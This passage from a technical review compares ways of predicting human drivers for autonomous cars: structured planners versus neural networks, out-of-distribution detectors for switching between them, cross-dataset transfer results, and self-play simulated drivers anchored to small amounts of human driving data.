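- One swerved away as soon as the robot angled slightly toward its lane.
- One planned a single step ahead instead of five.

The others changed what the driver cared about or could do:

- One was more comfortable with cars beside it than with cars in its own lane.
- One disliked having cars in its blind spots.
- One could accelerate and turn only half as hard.
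- One was just as limited and also stopped in panic when a car came within two car lengths behind it.
- An aggressive driver gained reward for being just in front of the robot.

When the researchers retrained the models on each altered driver, the structured model performed better with little data. The networks caught up in most cases but did not overtake it, even though the researchers gave them data from idealized exploration where possible.

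The January 2019 version of the study used a different task and reached a different conclusion. In that task, the robot started behind the human and did best by pressing the human to move aside. The network trained on its own interactions almost matched the structured model, though it needed about a hundred times as much data. It outperformed the structured model with some of the altered drivers, and needed about 500 samples to do so with the driver that planned a single step ahead. With the panicking driver, the robot using the network changed lanes and passed at full speed, while the robot using the structured model barely got around the stopped car.

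The starting position probably explains much of the difference. A robot that comes up behind another car influences it even if its model predicts no influence, so it collects the data it needs, while a robot waiting to merge doesn't get that data automatically. The revised paper notes that in a task like the earlier one, even random predictions could be as useful as accurate ones. The results from the two tasks conflict on whether a network with enough data outperforms a wrong theory, and two tasks are too few to establish which approach is better in general.

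Swamy and colleagues also tested transfer to new people in a familiar setting by training the models on the original driver and using them with the altered drivers without retraining. The structured model did better overall. The short-sighted, weaker and panicking drivers all drove more slowly, which made merging easier. The structured model kept predicting that the driver would make room, so the robot kept merging and sometimes earned more reward than with the original driver. The slower drivers were outside the network's training distribution, and it predicted them poorly. The structured model also did better with the aggressive driver and the one with blind spots. Both models still did well with the driver that disliked cars in its blind spots and the one that swerved early, because these behaved much like the original. But the test measured the robot's reward, so a high score does not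 show that the model predicted the altered drivers correctly.

All of these drivers were programs. The structured model came from *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), which also tested it with real people. The robot car in that paper backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first, although nobody had programmed this as a signal. The user study suggested that the robot could bring about the reactions it planned for. A longer version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), adds a robot that inches forward to find out what kind of driver the other person is. These studies support the assumption that people respond to a robot's movements roughly as a planner would, but they did not compare the structured model with a trained network.

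### When a wrong prediction leads to a better plan

In the study's oddest result, an inaccurate prediction helped the robot merge in front of the aggressive driver. The structured model predicted that this driver would slow down for the robot more than it actually did, so the robot merged. It received more reward than the robot with the network, whose reward did not improve with more data. The error helped because the robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead. Over those few steps, an accurate prediction would have made merging look like a bad choice, even though merging increased the robot's reward over the whole drive.

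Swamy and colleagues stress that part of the structured model's advantage came from lucky errors of this kind. They write that in another environment, a wrong theory and a short-sighted planner could work badly together, and they expect that a network with the right data would usually outperform the structured model. The robot's own reward was also the only measure of the merge's success. In the 2019 version, the researchers weighted forward progress ten times as heavily for the robot as for the human, to make the robot more aggressive.

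A robot that expects too much cooperation from other drivers can crash. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, tested merges with a much more capable predictor, a transformer that forecasts traffic step by step. Their simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative, with 20 runs per scenario. Their full method accounts for several possible reactions to each of the robot's plans and updates the probabilities of those reactions as the robot moves, so it soon rates a merge as risky if the other driver does not yield. With this method, the robot completed 75% of merges into an adjacent lane, compared with 37.5% when the predictions left out the robot's plan. Three simpler ways of including the plan also led to more completed merges than leaving it out, but on a highway ramp they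 overestimated how readily other drivers would yield, and the robot crashed in 15% to 25% of runs. The full method had no crashes on the ramp.

The choice of planner can also limit how much accurate predictions improve driving when the planner cannot influence other road users. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested several predictors with two planners in 50 scenes where other road users replayed recorded movements and could not react. One planner used only the most likely forecast, and the other kept backup plans for several. With the first planner, even perfect predictions, taken from the recordings, gave a driving score of only 0.746 out of 1. With the second, every neural predictor scored at least 0.790. With the first planner, simply extrapolating each road user's current motion scored 0.697, as well as the best networks. Yet its average displacement error, the mean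 distance between predicted and actual positions along a path, was at least 1.5 meters, compared with 0.94 for one of those networks, even when only the best of several forecasts counted.

Better predictions still help in some systems. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines what driving networks represent internally about nearby cars and finds that they often fail to predict those cars' positions in near-collisions. Restoring this ability improved the planned paths.

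A human model can also serve as a training partner for a robot, and there too, accuracy doesn't reliably show which model will work best. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained robots against eight models of highway drivers and six models of people handing over an object. They then tested each robot against versions of all the models for its task, fitted to separate human data. No measure of closeness to human behavior reliably identified the best training partner across both tasks. In the handover task, selecting a model by Fréchet distance, a widely used measure, led to the worst partner in every configuration they tried.

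Training with the same type of driver used in the test was not always best either. Against one rule-based driver model, the robot trained with that model earned an average reward of 26.9, but five robots trained with other models earned more. Three of those five had trained with neural networks fitted to human driving, which crashed in 45% to 63% of simulated drives, while the rule-based drivers almost never crashed. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult partners can make a robot more robust if their behavior has some structure. Cars that accelerated at random crashed even more often, and the robots trained with them performed poorly.

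## Real traffic on unseen roundabout exits and maps

The drivers in the lane-merge study were computer programs. Sun and colleagues compared the same two kinds of predictor, a neural network and a planner, on real traffic from INTERACTION, a public dataset that covers roundabouts, merges and other busy junctions. They trained both on some of the recordings, then tested them on roundabout exits and maps that were missing from the training data. They used the recordings of human drivers in those test locations only to score the predictions.

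### Fitting and running the two predictors

Each example lasts 40 time steps. A predictor takes the movements of all the cars during the first 10 steps as input and outputs one car's path over the remaining 30. The network is recurrent, meaning it processes each car's past positions one step at a time. It then combines the results for nearby cars so that it can learn how they affect one another.

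The planner applies the Boltzmann formula to whole paths, with costs in place of rewards. A path's cost is a weighted sum of features. These measure how far the car's speed is from the speed limit, how hard or jerky its acceleration is, how close it gets to other cars, and how far its following distance is from the one given by a standard traffic formula. They also include the distance to a short-term goal, which is either the next stop sign or the point the car would reach at the speed limit. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from the recorded paths.

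To predict a car, the planner searches for a path with a low cost. That cost depends on where the other cars will be, so the planner predicts them first. It starts with the farthest car, which it assumes will keep its current speed, and works inward. It uses the traffic formula to predict cars that follow another car, and searches for a low-cost path for each of the rest.

Both predictors also received the route that the car would follow, including its exit. This made the task easier, because neither had to predict where the driver was heading. It probably helped the planner more than the network, because the planner measures positions along the route and can only predict travel along it, while the network can ignore the route.

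### Results on new exits, new maps and noisy data

In the first experiment, the researchers trained on 1,948 examples of cars taking one exit of a roundabout and tested on all the exits. In the second, they trained on 39,764 examples from every exit of that roundabout and tested on other maps. In the third, they trained on all the maps and added random errors to the cars' past positions in the test, which simulates poor sensors rather than a new place. The table gives the average displacement error in meters.

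| Experiment | Network, familiar data | Network, changed data | Planner, familiar data | Planner, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.527 | 2.965 | 0.721 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.367 | 1.691 | 0.822 | 1.063 |
| Noisy positions | 0.356 | 7.086 | 0.819 | 1.043 |

The network was more accurate than the planner in every test on familiar data, but less accurate after every change in setting. At the new exits, the network's error rose to more than five times its previous level, while the planner's rose by 11%. Sun and colleagues note that the changes in setting are less drastic than they sound, since each example covers only a short stretch of a known route.

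At the new exits, the network sometimes predicted a sharp turn toward the exit it had been trained on, or a path straight through an obstacle. The planner could not make the first mistake because it was restricted to the correct route. The study did not include a network with the same restriction, so it is unclear how much of the planner's advantage came from modeling what drivers want and how much came from the restriction. The restriction also caused errors when the dataset listed the wrong route, because the planner followed it anyway.

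The planner's model of drivers did help in one case that has little to do with the route, when cars were stopped or crawling because of a stop sign or congestion. Many of the network's worst errors involved these cars, even on familiar roads. They were rare in the data, and the network predicted that they would move on, while the planner correctly predicted that they would wait.

### Switching from the network to the planner

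Since each predictor was better in different conditions, Sun and colleagues combined them. Their hybrid uses the network by default and switches to the planner when a detector signals that the network is likely to be wrong. They compared four detectors, none of which had access to the test data in advance:

- **Ensemble disagreement.** Five copies of the network learn from the same data, starting from different random weights. The hybrid switches if their predicted end points are far apart.
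- **A generative model of the inputs.** One network learns to produce fake driving histories and another learns to tell them from real ones. The hybrid switches if the second network classifies a new history as fake.
- **A classifier of bad predictions.** This network sees the situation and the prediction, and learns which predictions had unusually large errors in the training data.
- **Observed motion.** The hybrid watches what the driver actually does for a number of steps, and switches if the network had given that movement a low probability.

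| Error after the change (m) | New exits | New maps | Noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2.965 | 1.691 | 7.086 |
| Planner alone | 0.80 | 1.063 | 1.043 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.270 | 0.937 | 2.269 |
| Generative model | 0.912 | not reported | 1.465 |
| Classifier | 0.680 | 0.742 | 1.059 |
| Observed motion, 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.846 | 1.521 |
| Observed motion, 30 steps | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.902 |

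The ensemble was the weakest detector at the new exits and with noisy positions, because its members often agreed on a wrong prediction. Many different rules fit the training data, and an ensemble is useful if its members learn different ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that the standard training procedure leads all five members to similar rules, despite their different starting points. If they all learn the same misleading pattern, for example that cars leave by a particular exit, they will make the same wrong prediction at the other exits.

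The generative model checked only the cars' past movements, because whole road scenes are hard to generate. It missed many cases because the past movements in new settings looked like those in familiar ones. For example, a car approaching a new exit may move just like one approaching a familiar exit.

The classifier did better by evaluating the prediction itself. A path that leaves the road or runs through a stop sign is suspect on any map, and the training data contained enough failures for the classifier to learn such patterns. It can still miss a wrong prediction that looks plausible.

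Checking against observed motion takes time, because the detector can't react until the driver does something unexpected. With 30 steps it identified every failure, but the forecast is only 30 steps long, so by then the prediction is useless. The 30-step row is best read as an estimate of how well switching could work with a nearly perfect detector. With five steps the delay is shorter, but the errors are larger.

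Switching between the planner and the network did not always improve on the planner alone. With noisy positions, the planner did slightly better than the hybrid with the classifier, and at the new exits only the hybrids with the classifier and the 30-step check did better than the planner. On the new maps, every hybrid did better than either predictor alone, so the network was still the better choice for some cars there.

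*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also reports that predictions in unfamiliar traffic often look coherent but are wrong, with no rise in the model's reported uncertainty. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, track prediction errors over time and adjust the alarm threshold to the driving context, which reduces both detection delays and false alarms.

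*Forecasting the Past* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't have to wait for new observations. It has a model predict the last five steps of movement that the model has already seen, then measures how strongly the prediction error would change the model's weights. At simulated intersections, the detector ranked a run that ended in a collision above a safe one 96.1% of the time, compared with about 65% for two detectors that reconstruct the input. On Shifts, a dataset for testing models under changed conditions, it scored only 70.9%, where 50% is chance.

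### Larger networks and more data

The network in these experiments was basic even in 2021, so its errors may not be representative of current networks. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted three large driving datasets to a common format, trained three newer models on each and tested them on the others. The table shows the results for MTR, a transformer with 60 million parameters. The score is the distance in meters between the car's actual position after six seconds and the closest of six predictions, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the model gave that prediction a low probability.

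| Training data | Examples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Every model did worse on a dataset it had not trained on, but the gap varied. MTR trained on Waymo was almost as good on nuScenes as MTR trained on nuScenes. This supports the argument that a flexible model mainly needs enough varied data. Variety mattered as well as quantity. When Feng and colleagues cut each training set to 30,000 examples, a smaller model called AutoBot still transferred best from Waymo, which has about twice the proportion of turns.

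Datasets differ in their sensors and labels as well as in their roads and drivers, so these gaps don't come only from human behavior. To control for this, the researchers also trained AutoBot on individual cities within one dataset. A model trained in Pittsburgh scored 2.4 there, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The side of the road can't fully explain these differences, because a model trained in Boston did worse in Pittsburgh (4.1) than in Singapore (3.4).

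*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) is the closest modern counterpart to the roundabout experiment. The researchers trained four recent models on Argoverse 2, a mostly American dataset, and tested them on German roundabouts. Wayformer, a transformer, had an average displacement error of 3.21 meters, counting only the best of six predictions, compared with 1.36 meters when it was trained on the roundabouts. Brief additional training on roundabout data reduced the Argoverse-trained model's error to 1.27 meters.

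The models trained on Argoverse 2 had trouble predicting the shape of a driver's path through a roundabout, but they were much better at judging whether a driver entering one would yield. In 97.8% of comparisons between a driver who went first and one who yielded, Wayformer correctly rated the former as more likely to go first, slightly more often than the version trained on roundabouts did. Both versions gave unreliable probabilities for these outcomes.

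More data does not guarantee better transfer. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, tested a small model that can only represent paths as smooth polynomial curves. When trained and tested on Argoverse 2, it had an error of 1.16 meters, compared with 0.90 for QCNet, a network with about 20 times as many parameters. On Waymo, the small model's error stayed about the same, while QCNet's rose by 0.41 meters to about 1.32. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a larger rise, 0.76 meters, for another network that had done about as well as QCNet on familiar data.

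This looks like the pattern from 2021, in which the more restricted model did worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. But when Yao and colleagues trained on Waymo, the larger dataset, and tested on Argoverse 2, the small model's error rose by 78%. They suggest that their version of the Waymo data was less noisy and easier to predict, so training on it prepared the model poorly for Argoverse 2.

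### Physics in place of goals

None of these later studies includes a planner with learned goals, so they cannot show whether one would still beat the best networks on unfamiliar roads. Some of them do test simpler built-in structure. The simplest is to assume that a car keeps its current speed and direction. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares this rule with MTR. With MTR trained on Waymo and both tested on the original Argoverse dataset, the rule had an error of 3.27 meters, against 6.85 for MTR. With the datasets swapped, MTR was better, at 5.03 meters against 6.57.

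Li and colleagues then built a hybrid that chooses between the constant-speed rule and MTR. Its selector is trained alongside the MTR network, so its training data include many of the network's bad early predictions. The hybrid's errors in the two directions were 3.05 and 4.41 meters, lower than either predictor's. A version that relied on disagreement within an ensemble did worse than the constant-speed rule in one direction and worse than MTR in the other.

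Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, build in more physics. Their model uses the equations of a simplified two-wheeled vehicle with position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$:

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta$$

A network estimates how the heading and speed change, and the equations turn these estimates into draft paths in which the vehicle cannot slide sideways. Another part of the model then adjusts the drafts to the road and the traffic. During training, the researchers replace half of the model's internal map features with random numbers and penalize any resulting change in the prediction. This pushes the model to rely on the other half, which they hope will capture what cities have in common.

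They tested the model zero-shot, without training it on any data from the target. In one test, models trained on Pittsburgh data predicted traffic in Boston and Singapore. In the other, models trained on a tenth of the Waymo data predicted traffic from nuPlan, a dataset covering four cities. The errors are again average displacement in meters for the best of six predictions.

| Model | Pittsburgh to nuScenes | Waymo to nuPlan |
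|---|---|---|
| Physics-guided model | 0.897 | 0.720 |
| Wayformer | 1.036 | 0.745 |
| MTR | 1.360 | 0.791 |
| Li and colleagues' hybrid | 3.655 | 3.122 |

Wayformer and MTR did reasonably well here, and with the more varied Waymo data the physics improved Wayformer's accuracy by only about 3%. The larger advantage in the first test is less certain than it looks, because Zong and colleagues chose the proportion of map features to protect by testing several on nuScenes, the target dataset, and keeping the best one. The error was 0.853 with half of the features protected, but 0.999 with 40% and 0.972 with 60%, both much closer to Wayformer's error.

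The hybrid's poor result shows how much switching depends on the fallback. A constant-speed path never turns, so it works badly at a junction, whereas the 2021 planner at least stayed on the road. The hybrid's scores also include no penalty for uncertainty about its best path, which would make sense if it had chosen the single constant-speed path almost every time, even though the networks were doing well.

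The physics-guided model includes the physics of how cars move but no theory of what drivers want. It has to learn from data, for example, that drivers stop for pedestrians. Its results therefore support building in facts that hold in every city, but they don't show whether those facts should include drivers' goals.

It would help to know in advance how well a predictor will transfer. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a compact version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on all the others, for 552 pairs in total. They also trained a separate network to summarize each dataset's traffic and measured how far apart the summaries were. Errors tended to rise with this distance. The rank correlation was 0.81, versus 0.62 for a simple comparison of average speeds.

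A developer could use this distance to choose training data, but computing it requires recordings of traffic from the target, so it can't be computed for a city that has only a map. Geographic distance is a poor substitute. *DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) found that a model trained at a single junction in Munich predicted cars in nuScenes about as well as one trained on nuScenes, with errors of 0.60 and 0.59 meters. Training on both reduced the error to 0.33 meters.

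## Simulated drivers for cities with no recorded driving

A city with no recorded driving usually still has a map of its lanes, their directions and the junctions. Public sources can add speed limits and roughly how busy the roads are. Researchers can build a simulator from this information and fill it with simulated drivers, which learn by trial and error to reach their destinations without crashing. They call this self-play because one policy controls every car and so trains alongside copies of itself.

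Most of this work aims to build better self-driving cars, but a policy that controls all the cars in a scene also amounts to a prediction of how people would drive there. Researchers can score that prediction by comparing it with recordings of real drivers. Self-play has a weakness as a predictor, since a policy can reach every destination safely without driving like a human. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a simulated driver rewarded only for arriving safely may end up driving backward, sliding sideways or keeping to the wrong side of the road. Copies of the driver that all break a convention in the same way don't crash into each other. One remedy is to train the self-play policy to stay close to an anchor policy, which is a model trained to imitate human driving data.

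### What the reward and the anchor supply

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, use an anchor to move simulated drivers from one city to another. Their reward is deliberately crude. A driver gets 1 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road, and nothing in the reward mentions speed, comfort or lanes. In simplified notation, training maximizes

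$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;-\; \lambda\, E_\pi\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^0(\cdot|o_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi^0$ is the anchor, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the driver observes at that step, and $H$ is the number of steps. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the anchor pulls. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

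$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \pi^0(a)\log\frac{\pi^0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose in some situation at a junction the anchor gives way 80% of the time and goes first 20% of the time. A new policy with the same odds has a penalty of 0. A policy that gives way half the time has a penalty of 0.19, and one that gives way only 5% of the time has a penalty of 1.91. The penalty grows without limit as the chance of giving way approaches zero. Training can therefore change how often the policy does the things people do, but dropping anything people do often brings a large penalty.

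The reward specifies the drivers' goals, which Wang and colleagues assume rather than infer from behavior. The map determines which movements achieve those goals. The anchor determines how people drive, such as how hard they accelerate and how much room they leave, and it matters most where different actions earn similar rewards. If two cars reach a junction together, either can go first without a crash, so the anchor largely determines which one does. On a lane narrower than any in the source city, following the anchor may take the car off the road, and the reward lost by doing so can then outweigh the penalty for departing from the anchor. This penalty resembles the term for departing from habit in Jarrett and colleagues' model of limited rationality, with the cloned policy as the habit.

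Self-play also addresses the compounding errors of behavior cloning, because the policy trains in the unfamiliar situations that its errors lead to. It learns from the simulator's reward in those situations, so it doesn't need the expert labels that DAgger requires.

### From Boston to Singapore

In the main test of their method, NOMAD, Wang and colleagues adapted simulated drivers from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. They first trained a policy to imitate the driving in 3,200 nine-second scenes recorded in Boston. A simple program then created 25,600 artificial scenes by placing cars on the lanes of the Singapore map and giving each car a goal farther along the lanes. It set the number of cars from the city's traffic density and their speeds from local speed limits. The researchers then trained the Boston policy further by self-play in those scenes for a billion steps, with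 its original version as the anchor.

The test used 800 recorded Singapore scenes in which the policy controlled every moving car. Each car's goal was the recorded driver's final position, so the policy did not have to predict any car's destination. A run counts as a success if the car gets within two meters of its goal in time, even if it hits something on the way.

The second measure is realism, and it comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a public benchmark for traffic simulators. It compares simulated and recorded driving on nine features in three groups:

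- The kinematic features are speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- The interactive features are distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether a collision happened.
- The map features are distance to the road edge and whether the car left the road.

The simulator runs each scene many times. For each feature $j$ and moment $t$, the benchmark estimates the probability $\hat p_{j,t}$ that a simulated car has about the same value as the recorded driver. The score for the feature is

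$$m_j = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \hat p_{j,t}\Big)$$

If half of the runs match the driver's speed at one moment and an eighth match it at the next, the speed score over the two moments is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.125} = 0.25$. The realism score is a weighted average over the nine features. Wang and colleagues give collisions and road departures twice the weight of the others.

| Policy tested in Singapore | Reached the goal (%) | Realism |
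|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.5 | 0.615 |
| Cloned from Boston drivers | 42.3 | 0.680 |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 55.5 | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore, no anchor | about 99 | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3 | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers, rounded to the simulator's steps | 88.3 | 0.806 |

NOMAD raised the success rate from 42% to over 90%, and realism from 0.68 to about 0.765. The ranges in the table cover snapshots of the policy from different points in training, and the snapshots that reached the most goals were slightly less realistic. The last row replays the real drivers with each movement rounded to the nearest one the simulator allows, so its realism is roughly the highest possible in this simulator.

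NOMAD also did better than the policy cloned from Singapore drivers, but that policy was a weak baseline. The recorded scenes add up to about eight hours, which is little for imitation learning. The policy cloned from Boston drivers reached only 56% of its goals even in Boston.

### Removing the anchor, the map and the missing data

Three further comparisons show which parts of the method mattered. Simulated drivers trained by self-play without the anchor reached nearly every goal in Singapore, but their realism score stayed at 0.65 to 0.70. The difference was especially clear in speed and acceleration, which the reward does not guide.

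To test whether the map mattered, the researchers kept the anchor and the self-play but trained only on Boston scenes. In Singapore, these drivers did better than the cloned policy, but they reached far fewer goals than NOMAD and were only slightly more realistic than the clone. Singapore's left-hand traffic explains little of the difficulty of transfer. When the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the Boston clone's success rate rose by less than two percentage points, to 44.0%. Traffic keeps right in both Boston and Pittsburgh, yet NOMAD improved transfer between them about as much as between the other pairs of cities. Wang and colleagues conclude that lane widths, junction layouts and traffic density account for much of the difference between cities.

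For the last comparison, the researchers cloned a policy from the 3,200 Singapore scenes, which NOMAD lacked, and then trained it by self-play in both recorded and artificial Singapore traffic. This policy did only modestly better than NOMAD, and the gap was much smaller than the one between NOMAD and the Boston clone.

It would be easy to conclude that a map tells us nearly everything about how people drive in a city. The details of the improvement support a narrower claim. The Boston clone failed to reach its goal in 57.7% of cases, and the failures break down as follows:

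| What happened in the failed runs (% of all runs) | Boston clone | NOMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| Collided, with or without leaving the road | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Ran out of time without either | 20.5 | 6.5 |

Most of the gain therefore came from staying on the road and arriving on time. The realism score followed the same pattern during training in Singapore: its map component rose from about 0.55 to 0.87, its interactive component barely changed, and its kinematic component fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. NOMAD's drivers fitted Singapore's streets much better than the Boston clone did, but their speeds and accelerations became less like real drivers' there.

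The test could not reveal much about how people interact, because half of the 800 test scenes began with three vehicles or fewer. If customs in dense traffic differ between the two cities, these scenes would hardly show it.

NOMAD also used slightly more information about Singapore than a map and public statistics. Wang and colleagues estimated the traffic density from recorded Singapore traffic, although they write that road sensors or aerial images could supply the same figure. Their map had no speed limits, so they used the highest starting speed of any vehicle recorded in each map segment. Moderate errors in the density made almost no difference, but large errors lowered the success rate. All the Singapore recordings come from a single district, so the training and test scenes share a road network. That is fair for a method that assumes access to the map, but NOMAD was not tested in the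 rest of Singapore.

### How much human driving the anchor needs

NOMAD's anchor came from eight hours of scenes, and Cornelisse and colleagues measured how far that amount could be reduced. They call their method spiced self-play because a little human data changes the result a lot. The reward is again 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and the penalty has the same form as NOMAD's. The policy starts from random behavior and trains for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

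The human data and the 10,000 held-out test scenes both come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, so the test measures how well the simulated drivers handle new scenes of a familiar kind, not how well they would do in a new city. In the main test, the policy controls one car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. These replays serve as a proxy for real people. A collision counts as at-fault if the controlled car runs into something in front of it. For comparison, the researchers used SMART, an imitation network that predicts traffic one short movement at a time, and fine-tuned it in simulation.

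| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, self-play (%) | At-fault collisions, SMART (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 25.0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 52 days | – | 1.6 |

The self-play drivers caused a third as many collisions with 30 minutes of human driving data as with none, and fewer than half as many as SMART trained on the full dataset. Using 3 or 30 hours of human data brought no clear improvement, since the results for all three amounts are within each other's margins of error.

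The anchor policy, cloned from 30 minutes of driving, was useful even though it drove poorly. On its own, it finished only 37% of the test scenes without a collision or leaving the road, while the self-play policy anchored to it finished 97%. The clone had apparently still learned something about how people move while driving.

A large part of that seems to be pace. Drivers trained by pure self-play hurry because later rewards are discounted. They finished in 38 steps on average, while the anchored drivers took 64. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the anchor reduced the average distance from the recorded human path from 13.3 to 5.6 meters along the direction of travel and from 2.4 to 1.3 meters across it. So even the unanchored policy took roughly the right route, but far too fast. Collisions were also milder with the anchor, and the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15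 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

The figure of 30 minutes does not include the recorded scenes that supplied the starting positions and goals for training. There were up to 50,000 of these scenes, which amount to 125 hours of traffic. When the researchers used only ten, at-fault collisions rose to about 14%, with or without an anchor. A developer in a new city would have to generate such scenes artificially, as Wang and colleagues did.

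The advantage over imitation also depends on the test. On the 200 scenes in which the most paths crossed, self-play with anchors from 30 minutes or more of driving had at-fault collision rates of 2.1% to 2.8%, compared with 2.7% for SMART trained on the full dataset and 4.9% for pure self-play. SMART scored highest on realism even in the main test, with 0.755, compared with 0.725 for anchored self-play and 0.680 for pure self-play. Avoiding collisions matters more than realism for a robot car, but realism may well matter more for predicting people, because people sometimes do things that a careful planner would not.

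### Training with no human driving at all

A researcher can also leave out the anchor and write a more detailed reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this in 2025 with GIGAFLOW, which uses near-optimal driving as a first guess at human driving. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms and randomized training conditions to produce natural and cautious driving. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms, which exposes the policy to a variety of driving styles during training. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that the training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving.

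*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Intuition, extends this approach. GIGAFLOW trained on synthetic maps, whereas TerraZero mostly uses maps from real driving recordings, but nothing else from those recordings. It adds roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and vehicles that follow fixed rules, and it randomizes the drivers' rewards and the physics of their cars. The reward resembles GIGAFLOW's, with terms for comfort, speed, staying centered in and aligned with the lane, and not driving backward.

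On the 2023 edition of the realism benchmark, TerraZero scored 0.632 and GIGAFLOW 0.619, compared with 0.722 for the recorded drivers. The 2024 edition allows a comparison with methods that use human data, which the table shows for cars only. SPACeR is an anchored self-play system whose anchor was trained on the full Waymo dataset, and CAT-K fine-tunes SMART in simulation. The displacement column gives the average distance from the recorded path for the closest of 32 simulated runs.

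| Method | Human driving used | Realism | Kinematic score | Displacement (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Full imitation | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.84 | 17.0 |
| SMART with CAT-K | Full imitation | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.47 | 6.0 |
| SPACeR | Anchor only | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.10 | 3.6 |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.412 | 6.07 | 0.6 |
| Self-play, simple reward | None | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.73 | 3.8 |

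TerraZero trained without any human driving, yet its realism score was almost the same as SPACeR's and higher than plain SMART's. But SMART's cars came much closer to the recorded paths, and their speeds and turns were more human. SMART scored lower largely because its cars crashed so often. In this edition, kinematic features make up only 20% of the score, interactive features 45% and map features 35%. Since the recorded drivers almost never crash or leave the road, a simulated driver earns many points just by being competent. A high score shows that traffic looks plausible overall, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict what a particular driver will do next.

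For pedestrians and cyclists, TerraZero fell further behind SPACeR, scoring 0.688 against 0.729. Human data may be harder to replace with a written reward when movement depends less on lanes, although the two systems differ in other ways.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether policies transfer to new cities. A policy trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and a policy whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Traffic keeps left in Singapore, but it did not on any of the first policy's training maps. The Singapore map supplied each lane's direction, and the policy had been rewarded in training for following it. Wu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the randomized physics and rewards. Even a policy trained on five synthetic towns did almost as well, on average across the test locations, as those trained on real maps.

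This seems to conflict with NOMAD, where practice on the target map was important. The rewards may explain part of the difference. NOMAD's reward has no term for lanes, so drivers trained in Boston could rely on habits that suited Boston's roads. TerraZero's reward encourages lane following, and its training covered more varied conditions. But the two studies scored realism differently, and TerraZero's transfer scores come from only about 100 scenes per combination of training and test location. The very small gaps between its policies' scores could also mean that the metric distinguishes poorly between competent drivers.

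### Other driving styles

A policy trained only with copies of itself may rely on how those copies behave. Wang and colleagues tested this by mixing drivers from five separate NOMAD training runs, and found no loss of success or realism. But all five runs used the same anchor and reward, so the drivers probably behaved similarly.

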